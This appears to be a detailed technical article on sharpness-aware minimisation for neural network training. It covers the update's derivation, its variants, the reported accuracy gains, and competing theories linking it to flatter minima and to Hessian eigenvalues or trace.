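# Why sharpness-aware minimisation improves generalisation

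## The method and the improvement to be explained

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues at Google Research introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for training neural networks, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM differs from ordinary training only in where it takes the gradient. At each step, it computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, then applies that gradient to the network's current weights. Networks trained with SAM usually make fewer mistakes on new data than networks trained without it. Researchers broadly accept this result but disagree about its cause.

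### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which form a vector w. The training loss L(w) is a penalty for wrong predictions, averaged over all the training examples. Test error is the share of wrong answers on a set of examples not used in training. A network generalises well if it does well on such unseen data.

A modern network can reach low training loss without generalising well, because it has enough weights to memorise its training data. Foret and colleagues point out that the loss of such a network has many minima, and that two with similar training loss can differ a good deal in how well they generalise. How well the network generalises therefore depends on which minimum the training algorithm reaches.

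The basic algorithm is gradient descent (GD). The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. GD steps the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data, so each step takes much less computation but is somewhat noisy.

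The gradient describes slope. For curvature one needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights; with a single weight it is just the ordinary second derivative. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement ε the Taylor expansion leaves

L(w + ε) − L(w) ≈ ½ εᵀHε

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. A step of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². For example, the valley L = ½(4x² + y²) has eigenvalues 4 and 1. Moving 0.5 from the minimum along x raises the loss by 0.5, while the same move along y raises it by 0.125. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction (4 here), and the sum of the eigenvalues is the trace (5).

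A flat minimum is one around which the loss rises slowly. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in identifying flatness with small Hessian eigenvalues. Some authors instead prefer the Hessian's trace, and others prefer the largest rise in loss within a given distance.

Curvature also limits the learning rate η. On L = ½λw² the gradient is λw, so each GD step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, and w shrinks towards zero only if η < 2/λ. With many weights, the direction of greatest curvature sets the limit, so GD on a quadratic loss converges only when η < 2/λ_max. *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Dai, Ahn and Sra, 2023) begins its analysis of SAM's stability from this standard fact.

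### Deriving the update

SAM starts from a different objective. In place of the loss at w, it minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of w:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of the perturbation ε, and ρ is the perturbation radius. Foret and colleagues split the inner maximum into the loss L(w) plus the most the loss can rise within the radius, which they call the sharpness. They motivate the objective with an upper bound on the loss on unseen data, and in training they add the usual penalty on large weights.

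Finding the true maximum at every step would be far too expensive for a network with millions of weights, so the derivation makes two approximations. The first replaces the loss near w with its tangent:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w)

Among all perturbations of length at most ρ, the one that makes the right-hand side largest points straight along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

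The perturbed weights w + ε̂ are the ascent point.

The other approximation enters when one differentiates L(w + ε̂) with respect to w. The ascent point depends on w in two ways, directly and through ε̂, which itself contains the gradient at w. By the chain rule, the full derivative is therefore

∇L(w + ε̂) + (dε̂/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε̂)

where dε̂/dw is the matrix that records how the uphill step changes as w changes. SAM keeps the first term and drops the second. Working out the matrix shows what goes missing. If u is the unit vector along ∇L(w), the dropped term equals (ρ/‖∇L(w)‖) H(I − uuᵀ)∇L(w + ε̂), where I is the identity matrix. In words: take the gradient at the ascent point, remove the part parallel to the original gradient, multiply what is left by the Hessian, and rescale. What remains is the SAM update:

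w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

To first order in ρ, the gradient at the ascent point is ∇L(w) + ρHu, where H is the Hessian of the loss at w and u is the unit vector along the gradient. The Hessian therefore influences each step even though the algorithm never computes it.

Suppose a model has a single weight w = 1 and loss L = ½·4·w², with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The gradient at w is 4, so GD moves to 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. SAM first moves uphill by 0.5 to the ascent point 1.5, where the gradient is 6. It then returns to w = 1 and applies that gradient, moving to 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4. Neither approximation introduces an error here. The worst point within 0.5 of w is 1.5, and the dropped term is zero because the uphill direction cannot rotate on a line.

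In a real network, dropping the term can make the update differ from the gradient of the objective. Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on the CIFAR-10 images with and without the term. The two kinds of update pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged as the network neared convergence. This is consistent with the factor ρ/‖∇L(w)‖ in the dropped term, which grows as the gradient shrinks. Surprisingly, the version without the term, which needs less computation, reached the lower test error, and they had no explanation for it.

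Estimating the inner maximum more accurately also helps little. When Foret and colleagues took five uphill steps instead of one, mean test error stayed at 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 16.72% to 16.60% on the harder CIFAR-100. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, saw no gain from extra steps in a smaller network on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 80.93% with one step and 80.65% with four. They also warn that the method is often misread. SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, so even a perfect estimate of the worst point would not ensure that the step lowers the worst-case loss around w.

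The objective explains where SAM came from better than why it works, so a good explanation has to fit the update that people use in practice.

### Versions of SAM

People run more than one. The rule above is normalised SAM: dividing by the gradient's norm fixes the length of the uphill step at ρ, however steep or shallow the slope. Unnormalised SAM leaves the division out:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w))

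The uphill step now has length ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so ρ is a multiplier rather than a distance, and its values are not directly comparable between the two versions. In the example above, with ρ still 0.5, the unnormalised uphill step has length 2. The ascent point is 3, the gradient there is 12, and the update moves the weight past the minimum to −0.2.

Practitioners mostly use the normalised version. Theorists often drop the normalisation to simplify the algebra. Behdin and Mazumder (2023) do so in *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, citing earlier work by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that found its effect negligible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with both versions and reported similar performance.

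Dai and colleagues show that normalised and unnormalised SAM can nevertheless behave very differently. For a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero) whose curvature never exceeds β, they prove that normalised SAM stays near the minimum whenever η < 2/β, the same condition that GD needs. Unnormalised SAM can diverge once η exceeds 2/(β + ρβ²). With β = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and about 0.17. At a learning rate of 0.2, GD on the one-weight example converges and normalised SAM stays bounded, but unnormalised SAM diverges, multiplying the weight by −1.4 at every step.

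The drawback of normalisation is that the uphill step does not shrink with the gradient, so normalised SAM with a constant learning rate gets only to within some neighbourhood of a minimum and then keeps moving. How much normalisation contributes to SAM's success is unsettled. Oikonomou and Loizou (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analyse normalised and unnormalised SAM as cases of a single update rule and list the benefits of normalisation among the open questions.

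The data behind each gradient matter too. Full-batch SAM computes both gradients on the entire training set, which suits theory and is impractical for large data sets. The mini-batch version of Foret and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch and compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by ρ along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient of the same mini-batch's loss at the ascent point.
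4. Go back to w and subtract η times this second gradient.

Each mini-batch therefore gets its own uphill direction. In their experiments, Foret and colleagues also split every batch across several processors, each of which perturbed the weights using only its own m examples, and then averaged the resulting gradients. This amounts to minimising a different quantity, which they named m-sharpness. It is the worst-case rise in loss for each group of m examples, averaged over the groups. A small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 tended to generalise better with smaller groups. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise describes small batches as the preferred choice in practice. A theorem about full-batch SAM therefore concerns a different algorithm from the one that produced the good test results.

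All these versions need two gradients per update where SGD needs one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Some other variants reduce this computation. *EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026), for example, replaces the uphill gradient with the direction from a running average of past weights to the current weights, and so needs only one gradient per update.

### The gains in accuracy

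Foret and colleagues tested SAM mainly on image classification. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000 classes. The networks were ResNets, the broader WideResNets, and PyramidNets, which widen gradually with depth. All three are residual convolutional networks, in which shortcut connections skip over layers. To compensate for SAM's extra computation on CIFAR, they ran SGD for both the normal number of epochs (passes through the training data) and twice that number, and reported the better score.

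Wang and colleagues presented a more recent comparison at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. They were proposing a competitor to SAM, so they had no obvious reason to overstate its performance. The table below compares test errors from both papers, in per cent. The CIFAR figures use only basic alterations of the training images, such as flips and shifted crops. The ImageNet figures from 2020 are each method's best over runs of 100, 200 and 400 epochs.

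| Data set and network | SGD, Foret and colleagues | SAM, Foret and colleagues | SGD, Wang and colleagues | SAM, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.64 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.44 | 2.70 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 18.45 | 16.58 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 19.7 | 14.6 | 18.12 | 15.54 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 23.98 | 23.30 |
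| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 22.19 | 21.46 |

The WideResNet rows agree closely, although different groups produced them almost six years apart. On CIFAR-100, SAM cuts the error rate by around two percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the errors. SAM also helped when fine-tuning networks pretrained on other data. Foret and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on ImageNet and got 11.39% error with SAM and 11.8% without. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and report 89.34% accuracy with SAM and 88.31% without. SAM also helped when training data was wrongly labelled.

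The size of the gain varies a lot. SAM reduced CIFAR-100 error only from 10.6% to 10.3% for a PyramidNet that already used strong regularisation and aggressive data augmentation. On ImageNet, the length of training matters most. The gain for ResNet-50 was 0.4 percentage points after 100 epochs, 0.9 after 200 and 1.4 after 400. Between 200 and 400 epochs, ResNet-101's error rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with ordinary training but fell from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM. The modest ImageNet gains in the 2026 comparison are consistent with this, since Wang and colleagues list a schedule of only 90 epochs.

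SAM's second gradient requires extra computation, which might explain its improvement over SGD in short runs of ResNet-50. Training for 100 epochs with SAM takes about as much computation as 200 epochs with SGD, and in that comparison SGD had slightly lower error (22.3% against 22.5%). Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement in the other comparisons. With the same numbers of epochs, SAM had lower error on ResNet-101 (20.2% against 20.9%), and when both numbers were doubled, it had lower error on ResNet-50 too (21.4% against 22.3%).

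Wang and colleagues do not mention doubling SGD's training budget, so their results may slightly overstate SAM's advantage. But in *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026), halving SAM's training from 200 epochs to 100 lowered the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 by only about half a point, from 83.04% to 82.49%. SAM's lead over SGD for the same network in the 2026 comparison is 1.9 points. The set-ups differ, so this is a rough comparison, but extra computation does not appear to be the main cause of SAM's advantage.

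### The flatness explanation and its two premises

The usual explanation takes the method's name at face value, and it rests on two premises:

- SAM finds flatter minima than GD or SGD does.
- Flatter minima generalise better.

Ratchatorn and Tanaka, like many others who propose variants of SAM, give this account in one sentence when they introduce the method. Foret and colleagues offered early evidence that SAM finds flatter minima. When they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, λ_max at convergence was about 24 without SAM and about 1 with it.

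The two premises need separate evidence. A drop in λ_max does not show that low curvature improves predictions. Even if both premises are true, most of SAM's improvement in accuracy might come from some other effect of the same update.

Several accounts do not rely on the claim that flatter minima generalise better. Behdin and Mazumder avoid it because sharp minima can also generalise well, and because writing a network's weights in a different form can change its sharpness. They instead calculate the prediction error of SAM and GD directly, in models simple enough to allow it, and find conditions under which SAM's error is lower. SAM's solutions in those models are also flatter, although the error calculation does not use flatness.

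## Which kind of sharpness the update reduces

SAM's update is derived from its objective through two approximations, either of which could change which minima the method prefers. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) found that the preference after both approximations depends on how many training examples are used to compute each gradient. SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, λ_max, when each gradient uses the whole training set, and the Hessian's trace when each gradient uses a single example.

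### Three definitions of sharpness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of how much the training loss rises when the weights move a distance ρ from w. The measures differ in the direction of the move.

- Worst-direction sharpness is the largest rise in any direction: the maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of L(w + ρv) − L(w). SAM's stated objective is the loss plus this quantity.
- Ascent-direction sharpness is the rise along the gradient: L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖) − L(w). SAM's first approximation puts it in place of the worst-direction sharpness.
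- Average-direction sharpness is the mean rise over random directions: E[L(w + ρg/‖g‖)] − L(w), where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, so that every direction is equally likely.

Average sharpness matters because the generalisation bound of Foret and colleagues is based on it. Worst-direction sharpness enters the bound only because it is at least as large as the average, and replacing the average with it makes the bound looser.

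Moving a distance ρ from a minimum along a unit vector v raises the loss by about ½ρ²vᵀHv. The rise is largest along the top eigenvector, so worst-direction sharpness is about ρ²λ_max/2. For any direction, vᵀHv equals the sum of λᵢvᵢ², where vᵢ is the component of v along the i-th eigenvector. The squares vᵢ² add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/D over all directions in a network with D weights. Average-direction sharpness is therefore about ρ²tr(H)/(2D).

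These two measures can rank minima in opposite orders. Suppose a model with two weights has one minimum with Hessian eigenvalues (10, 1) and another with (6, 6), and let ρ = 0.1.

| Measure | Eigenvalues (10, 1) | Eigenvalues (6, 6) | Flatter minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max | 10 | 6 | (6, 6) |
| Worst-direction sharpness | 0.05 | 0.03 | (6, 6) |
| Trace | 11 | 12 | (10, 1) |
| Average-direction sharpness | 0.0275 | 0.03 | (10, 1) |

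Ascent-direction sharpness is undefined at a minimum, because the gradient there is zero and has no direction. At a nearby point w, it is approximately ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½ρ²uᵀHu, where u is the unit vector along the gradient, so its value depends on the gradient's direction.

### What each objective would favour

Wen and colleagues first suppose that an ideal optimiser minimises the loss plus one of these sharpness terms, with ρ very small. The solution then lies almost at a minimum of the ordinary loss, and the sharpness term determines which one. As the expansions suggest, worst-direction sharpness selects the minimum with the smallest λ_max, and average-direction sharpness selects the one with the smallest trace. However, sharpness differs between minima only by amounts of order ρ², so an optimiser that leaves a larger error than that in the objective need not favour flatter minima.

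When ascent-direction sharpness is minimised, it depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, because an ideal optimiser can move to whichever point near a minimum gives the lowest value. Take the valley L = ½(10x² + y²) with ρ = 0.1. At a point displaced very slightly along y, the gradient points along y, and an uphill step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.005. At a point displaced very slightly along x instead, the same size of step raises the loss by about 0.05. The optimiser therefore does best at the first point, where the objective depends on the curvature of 1 and not on the curvature of 10. It cannot lower the objective further by using a direction of zero curvature, because near the minima the gradient lies almost entirely in the curved directions.

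Ascent-direction sharpness depends on the smallest eigenvalue, so a minimum with eigenvalues (10, 1) counts as flatter than one with (6, 6). If SAM minimised this sharpness exactly, it would not need to reduce λ_max.

### Why full-batch SAM reduces λ_max anyway

The actual update does not stay at the points that the ascent-direction objective favours. On a quadratic loss, one step of normalised full-batch SAM multiplies the displacement along the i-th eigenvector by

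1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖∇L(w)‖

The first two terms are the same as in gradient descent. The third grows with the square of the curvature and becomes very large when the gradient is small.

In the same valley with η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, if the weights move only along the shallow direction y, SAM ends up hovering about 0.0026 from the minimum, where the gradient's norm is also about 0.0026. This motion is unstable because, by the formula, any slight displacement along x grows more than 190-fold in the next step. If the weights move only along the steep direction x, SAM jumps from one side of the minimum to the other at a distance of about 0.033, where the gradient's norm is about 0.33. This motion is stable because a small displacement along y shrinks by 6.5% at each step.

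Wen and colleagues analyse SAM on any quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction, a unique largest eigenvalue and ηλ_max < 1. They prove that, from almost every starting point, the weights' displacement from the minimum turns until it lies along the top eigenvector. They extend the result to general losses near a set of minima, where the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector falls to order ρ. SAM's uphill step then points in the worst direction, even though the update never explicitly computes that direction.

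This alignment determines how the weights drift along the set of minima. The simplest case is the loss L = ½a(s)x², where x measures position across a valley and s position along it. Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and a(s) is the curvature there. The slope of the loss along the valley is ½a′(s)x², which is zero at x = 0, so GD stops when it reaches the valley floor. SAM evaluates the slope at a distance ρ from the floor, where it is about ½a′(s)ρ², so each step changes s by about −½ηρ²a′(s). In effect, SAM performs gradient descent on the curvature with a very small learning rate, ½ηρ². The ascent point can be on either side of the valley, because the slope depends on the square of the distance.

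When the loss curves in several directions, the uphill step lies along the top eigenvector, so the update reduces λ_max. Wen and colleagues show that the weights move among the minima along the path that reduces λ_max fastest. This is an implicit bias, a preference that comes from the update rule rather than the objective. An optimiser that kept the dropped gradient term would minimise the ascent-direction objective itself and would favour different minima.

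They illustrate the difference on a loss with four weights, F₁(x₁, x₂)x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂)x₄², where F₁ is always larger than F₂ and both are positive. The minima form a plane, x₃ = x₄ = 0, on which F₁ and F₂ determine the two curvatures. Each method they ran quickly reached near-zero loss and then moved slowly along the plane. Full-batch SAM moved to where F₁ is smallest, gradient descent on the ascent-direction objective to where F₂ is smallest, and SAM on one term of the loss at a time to where F₁ + F₂ is smallest.

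This may help explain why Foret and colleagues got lower test error when they dropped the term, a result they could not explain. The link is tentative, since they trained on mini-batches and the theory here concerns full-batch gradients and very small ρ.

### Single examples and the trace

When SAM draws one example at a time, the ascent direction automatically matches the worst direction near a minimum. Let f_k(w) be the model's output on example k, a single number, and suppose the model fits every label exactly. The Hessian of that example's loss is then a positive constant times ∇f_k∇f_kᵀ. Its only non-zero eigenvalue has eigenvector ∇f_k, which is therefore the worst direction. Near the minimum, the gradient of the example's loss, which sets the ascent direction, also points along ∇f_k because changing the weights can affect that loss only through the output.

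Each step then reduces the only non-zero eigenvalue of the drawn example's Hessian, which is therefore also that Hessian's trace. Over many steps, the average of these traces falls. This average equals the trace of the full training loss's Hessian, because that Hessian is the average of the per-example Hessians. Single-example SAM therefore favours the minimum with the smallest trace, which in the example above is (10, 1), whereas full-batch SAM favours (6, 6).

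The argument does not hold for batches of intermediate size. Wen and colleagues give an example with two quadratic losses whose Hessians have different top eigenvectors. No single displacement can align with both, so the gradients of the two losses cannot both point in their worst directions. Analysing ordinary mini-batch SAM would require knowing how the gradient's direction varies over training, a problem they leave open.

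### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the minima form a smooth, connected surface along which the weights can drift. If the minima were isolated points, a very small ρ could not move the weights from one to another. Wen and colleagues motivate this assumption with other researchers' experiments, which connected separately trained networks by paths of low loss. They also assume that the Hessian has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues everywhere on the surface, and that this number is the largest the surface's dimension allows.

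The full-batch theorem also requires λ_max to be strictly larger than the second eigenvalue along the path. The minimum with eigenvalues (6, 6) violates this condition, so the theorem covers the approach to such a minimum but not the minimum itself. The single-example theorem assumes exact interpolation, one output per example and a loss with a finite minimum at the correct label. Squared error satisfies the last condition, but the cross-entropy loss that most image classifiers use does not, because with ordinary labels it keeps falling as the network grows more confident.

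Both results also apply in the limit of small η and ρ, where training has two phases. In the first, SAM follows the same path as GD with tiny steps and gets close to the surface of minima after roughly ln(1/ρ)/η steps. Sharpness falls in the second phase, which takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that is 4,000 steps times a constant that depends on the problem.

For full-batch SAM, the theorem also requires the ratio ρ/η to be small, which practical settings do not obviously satisfy. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained residual networks with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold twice. The best ρ was usually 0.1, so ρ/η began at 1 and ended at 100. The theorem shows how SAM can reduce λ_max, but it does not reliably predict how much SAM reduces it in a training run like theirs.

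### A model based on gradient noise

Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, approximate SAM's sequence of updates with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion with a steady drift and random fluctuations. They prove that averages computed from the equation, such as the mean loss, stay within order η (the learning rate) of those for the actual algorithm, provided the perturbation radius ρ is at most of order √η.

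For normalised mini-batch SAM, the drift runs downhill on

L(w) + ρE‖∇L_B(w)‖

where L_B is the loss on a random mini-batch and E is the average over mini-batches. For unnormalised SAM, the extra term is (ρ/2)E‖∇L_B(w)‖². The origin of this penalty is easiest to see in the unnormalised version. To first order in ρ, its gradient is ∇L_B + ρH_B∇L_B, where H_B is the Hessian of L_B, and H_B∇L_B is exactly the gradient of ½‖∇L_B‖². SAM therefore behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus a penalty on steep slopes.

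The random part of the update depends on curvature. If the mini-batch noise is the same everywhere, unnormalised SAM multiplies the noise along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ρλ. Compagnoni and colleagues solve the equation for a quadratic loss with equal noise in every direction. Their solution implies that fluctuations raise the average loss in each direction by an amount proportional to 1 + ρλ, whereas for SGD the increase is the same at every curvature. SAM is therefore noisier in sharp minima, and they argue that it leaves these minima more readily than SGD.

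In experiments by Compagnoni and colleagues on a quadratic loss and three small network problems, the SDEs tracked the real algorithms closely, and the loss under SAM was higher and more variable when curvature or ρ was larger. These results support the equations better than they support the conclusion that SAM settles in flatter minima of a large network, which is inferred from the noise. The penalty also has a drawback, because the gradient vanishes at saddle points (where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others) as well as at minima. When full-batch SAM started very close to a saddle point of a linear autoencoder, it failed to move away, while the other optimisers tested escaped.

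Compagnoni and colleagues explain flatness differently from Wen and colleagues. In the full-batch case, the gradient penalty is zero at every minimum, so it cannot favour one over another, and neither can mini-batch noise, since there is none. Yet Wen and colleagues prove that full-batch SAM moves steadily towards lower λ_max. The two results even seem to contradict each other, because Compagnoni and colleagues prove that SAM behaves essentially like SGD when ρ is of order η or smaller, which includes the range where the full-batch theorem applies.

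The two results concern different lengths of training. The SDE is accurate for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the drift along the minima takes about 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is longer by a factor of 1/ρ², or 400 at ρ = 0.05. Over the shorter period the drift is too small to notice, because it comes from a term of size ρ², which is no larger than the error allowed in the SDE approximation when ρ is of order √η.

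*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) fills part of this gap with an SDE that keeps the next term. That term has size ρ²/2 and involves the change in curvature along the gradient's direction, which drives the drift in the analysis by Wen and colleagues. The longer expansion also allows ρ to be as large as order η^(1/3). On this evidence, the gradient penalty and the reduction in curvature are successive terms in the expansion of one update, and both can have an effect.

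### Test error against the number of examples

Theory predicts different effects for one example and for the full training set, so it matters which version produces the gains in accuracy. The experiments on m-sharpness address this by varying m, the number of examples that share an uphill step. Foret and colleagues found lower test error at smaller m. They also tested how well sharpness predicts generalisation, using two sets of trained networks from a 2020 competition on that problem. Sharpness computed on smaller groups carried more information about the gap between training and test performance.

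Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128. They compared no perturbation, random perturbations, ordinary SAM with m = 128, and a version meant to represent perturbations based on the full training set. Only ordinary SAM improved test error substantially. When they split batches of 256 into groups of 256, 64, 16 or 4, the gain grew steadily as the groups became smaller.

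Their full-training-set version was an approximation, however, because they took the uphill step with one mini-batch and the downhill gradient with another. The uphill direction was therefore as noisy as in ordinary SAM. In *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) instead define the uphill step by the gradient of the entire training loss and use a mini-batch only for the downhill gradient. The table gives their test accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128.

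| Examples behind each uphill step | Normalised SAM | Unnormalised SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.72 | 80.66 |
| 16 | 80.47 | 80.46 |
| 32 | 80.02 | 80.02 |
| 64 | 79.35 | 79.16 |
| 128 (the whole mini-batch) | 78.90 | 78.94 |
| The whole training set | 78.15 | 78.63 |

SGD reached 78.91% with twice as many epochs. Ordinary SAM therefore gained nothing over SGD on this network, although it gained 1.7 points on a WideResNet in the same study. Perturbations from the whole training set did slightly worse than SGD, and groups of 8 did 1.8 points better than SGD. Using groups of 8 is slow on a single processor, which has to handle them one after another. An epoch took 175 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for ordinary SAM.

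Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two possible explanations for the benefit of small groups, and their experiments supported neither. The first was that a single uphill step finds the worst point more accurately when fewer examples contribute to the loss. One step did fall further short of the true maximum at larger m, by up to a factor of about ten, but training with ten uphill steps instead of one at m = 256 did not noticeably improve test error. The second was that the benefit comes from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch and is known to regularise more strongly with small batches. When they replaced it with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch, small groups still helped.

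Luo and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gradient penalty. The average squared norm of a gradient computed on m examples is ‖∇L‖² + tr(V)/m, where V is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients and tr(V) is its trace. For unnormalised SAM the penalty thus becomes

(ρ/2)‖∇L(w)‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(V(w))

Reducing m from 128 to 8 makes the second part of the penalty 16 times as strong. It disappears if the uphill step uses the whole training set. Normalised SAM has no equally simple formula, but its penalty also grows as m shrinks if the single-example gradients follow a Gaussian or similar distribution.

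To connect this with flatness, they treat V as approximately equal to the Hessian near a minimum when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy. Penalising tr(V) then amounts to penalising the Hessian's trace, which agrees with what Wen and colleagues proved for single examples. The approximation can fail in overparameterised networks, because when a model fits every example exactly, every single-example gradient is zero and so is V, but with squared error the Hessian generally is not. In direct measurements, SAM did reduce tr(V), which at the end of training was 572 with SGD and 198 with ordinary SAM.

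*VASSO* (2025) objects to explanations of this kind. If noise in the uphill step were the cause, SAM should work equally well when the uphill and downhill gradients come from different mini-batches of the same size, since the noise is equally large, but it works less well. This shows that a noisy uphill step is not enough, but it is consistent with the formula above. The tr(V) term arises because the same examples supply both gradients, which makes their noise correlated. With independent mini-batches the noise is uncorrelated, and the term averages to zero. The stand-in that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used is the same kind of experiment, and it also brought little improvement. *VASSO* also questions whether smaller groups help in every setting, so the trend may be less general than these image-classification results suggest.

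The weak effect of random perturbations is weaker evidence against the trace explanation than it first appears. Random perturbations penalise average-direction sharpness, which is proportional to the trace, but they do so far less strongly than SAM with small groups. Their penalty is ρ² × trace/(2D), where D is the number of weights, whereas the penalty for single-example SAM is ρ² × trace/2. In a network with ten million weights, random perturbations would have to be about 3,200 times as long to penalise the trace equally, and the second-order expansion is unlikely to hold at such distances.

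### Consequences for theories of full-batch SAM

The clearest theorem about λ_max concerns full-batch SAM, which seems to improve accuracy very little. The full-batch analysis can still be right about how the update moves. But if SAM helped mainly by lowering λ_max, computing the perturbation from the whole training set should give much of the same benefit, and in these experiments it did not.

Both experiments took the downhill gradient from a mini-batch, so neither ran SAM entirely on full batches. In the version that Luo and colleagues define, the average step at any given weights still equals the full-batch step, but individual steps are noisy. That noise might prevent the gradient from lining up with the top eigenvector, in which case λ_max might not have fallen much. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish this from a fall in λ_max without a fall in test error.

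Foret and colleagues measured a drop in λ_max from about 24 to 1, but they used mini-batch SAM, to which neither theorem applies. The drop does not show that SAM acts on λ_max itself, because an update that acted only on the trace would eventually reduce λ_max too. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so λ_max cannot exceed the trace.

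## Oscillation across a valley and drift toward flatter minima

Wen and colleagues proved that full-batch SAM moves among minima towards lower λ_max. Shortly before, Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, had worked out the motion that causes this. On a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, normalised full-batch SAM ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum. Where curvature varies between minima, each jump also moves the weights slightly towards a flatter one. The fixed length of the uphill step can keep SAM from converging, and if the step is too long, SAM can stop where the training loss is still high.

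### The two-point cycle

Take a single weight with loss L = ½λw². The gradient at w is λw, and the ascent point lies ρ farther from the minimum than w does. For positive w, the SAM update is therefore

w ← w − ηλ(w + ρ) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηλρ

and for negative w it is the mirror image. GD would only multiply w by 1 − ηλ. SAM also subtracts ηλρ, which stays the same size as w shrinks, so once w is small enough the step overshoots the minimum. A jump from r to −r repeats forever if −r = (1 − ηλ)r − ηλρ, which gives

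r = ηρλ/(2 − ηλ)

The cycle is stable when ηλ < 1. Once the weight starts jumping across the minimum, a distance of r + e becomes r − (1 − ηλ)e at the next step, so the error shrinks with each step.

The one-weight example used earlier, with λ = 4, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, has r = 0.125. Starting from 1, SAM moves the weight to 0.4, 0.04, −0.176, 0.094, −0.143 and 0.114, and the weight gradually settles into alternating between 0.125 and −0.125. It is much closer to the minimum at the second step, when it equals 0.04, than it is in the long run.

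With many weights, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the same cycle appears along the steepest direction, with λ_max in place of λ. The result holds for any ρ, under these conditions:

- The loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.
- One eigenvalue is strictly larger than all the others.
- The learning rate is below 1/(2λ_max), a quarter of the limit for GD.
- The starting point comes from a continuous probability distribution, which rules out unlucky starts such as one with no component along the steepest direction.

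Their proof flips the sign of the weights at every second step, so that a point jumping between r and −r appears to stand still. In these new coordinates, SAM on a quadratic loss is ordinary gradient descent on a different function. With one weight, that function is

J(u) = (2 − ηλ)u²/(2ηρ) − λ|u|

With one weight, J is shaped like a W, with a peak at zero and its lowest points at r and −r. With several weights, J has a pair of stationary points along every eigenvector, but only the pair along the steepest direction are minima. At the others, J still falls in some direction, so even a slight disturbance makes SAM move away from them.

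The proof guarantees convergence to the cycle only after a number of steps that grows with the fifth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian. For a ratio of 10, that is a factor of 100,000. A network's Hessian usually has many eigenvalues close to zero, which makes the ratio much larger. The bound may be very loose, but the theorem gives little assurance that a real training run reaches the cycle.

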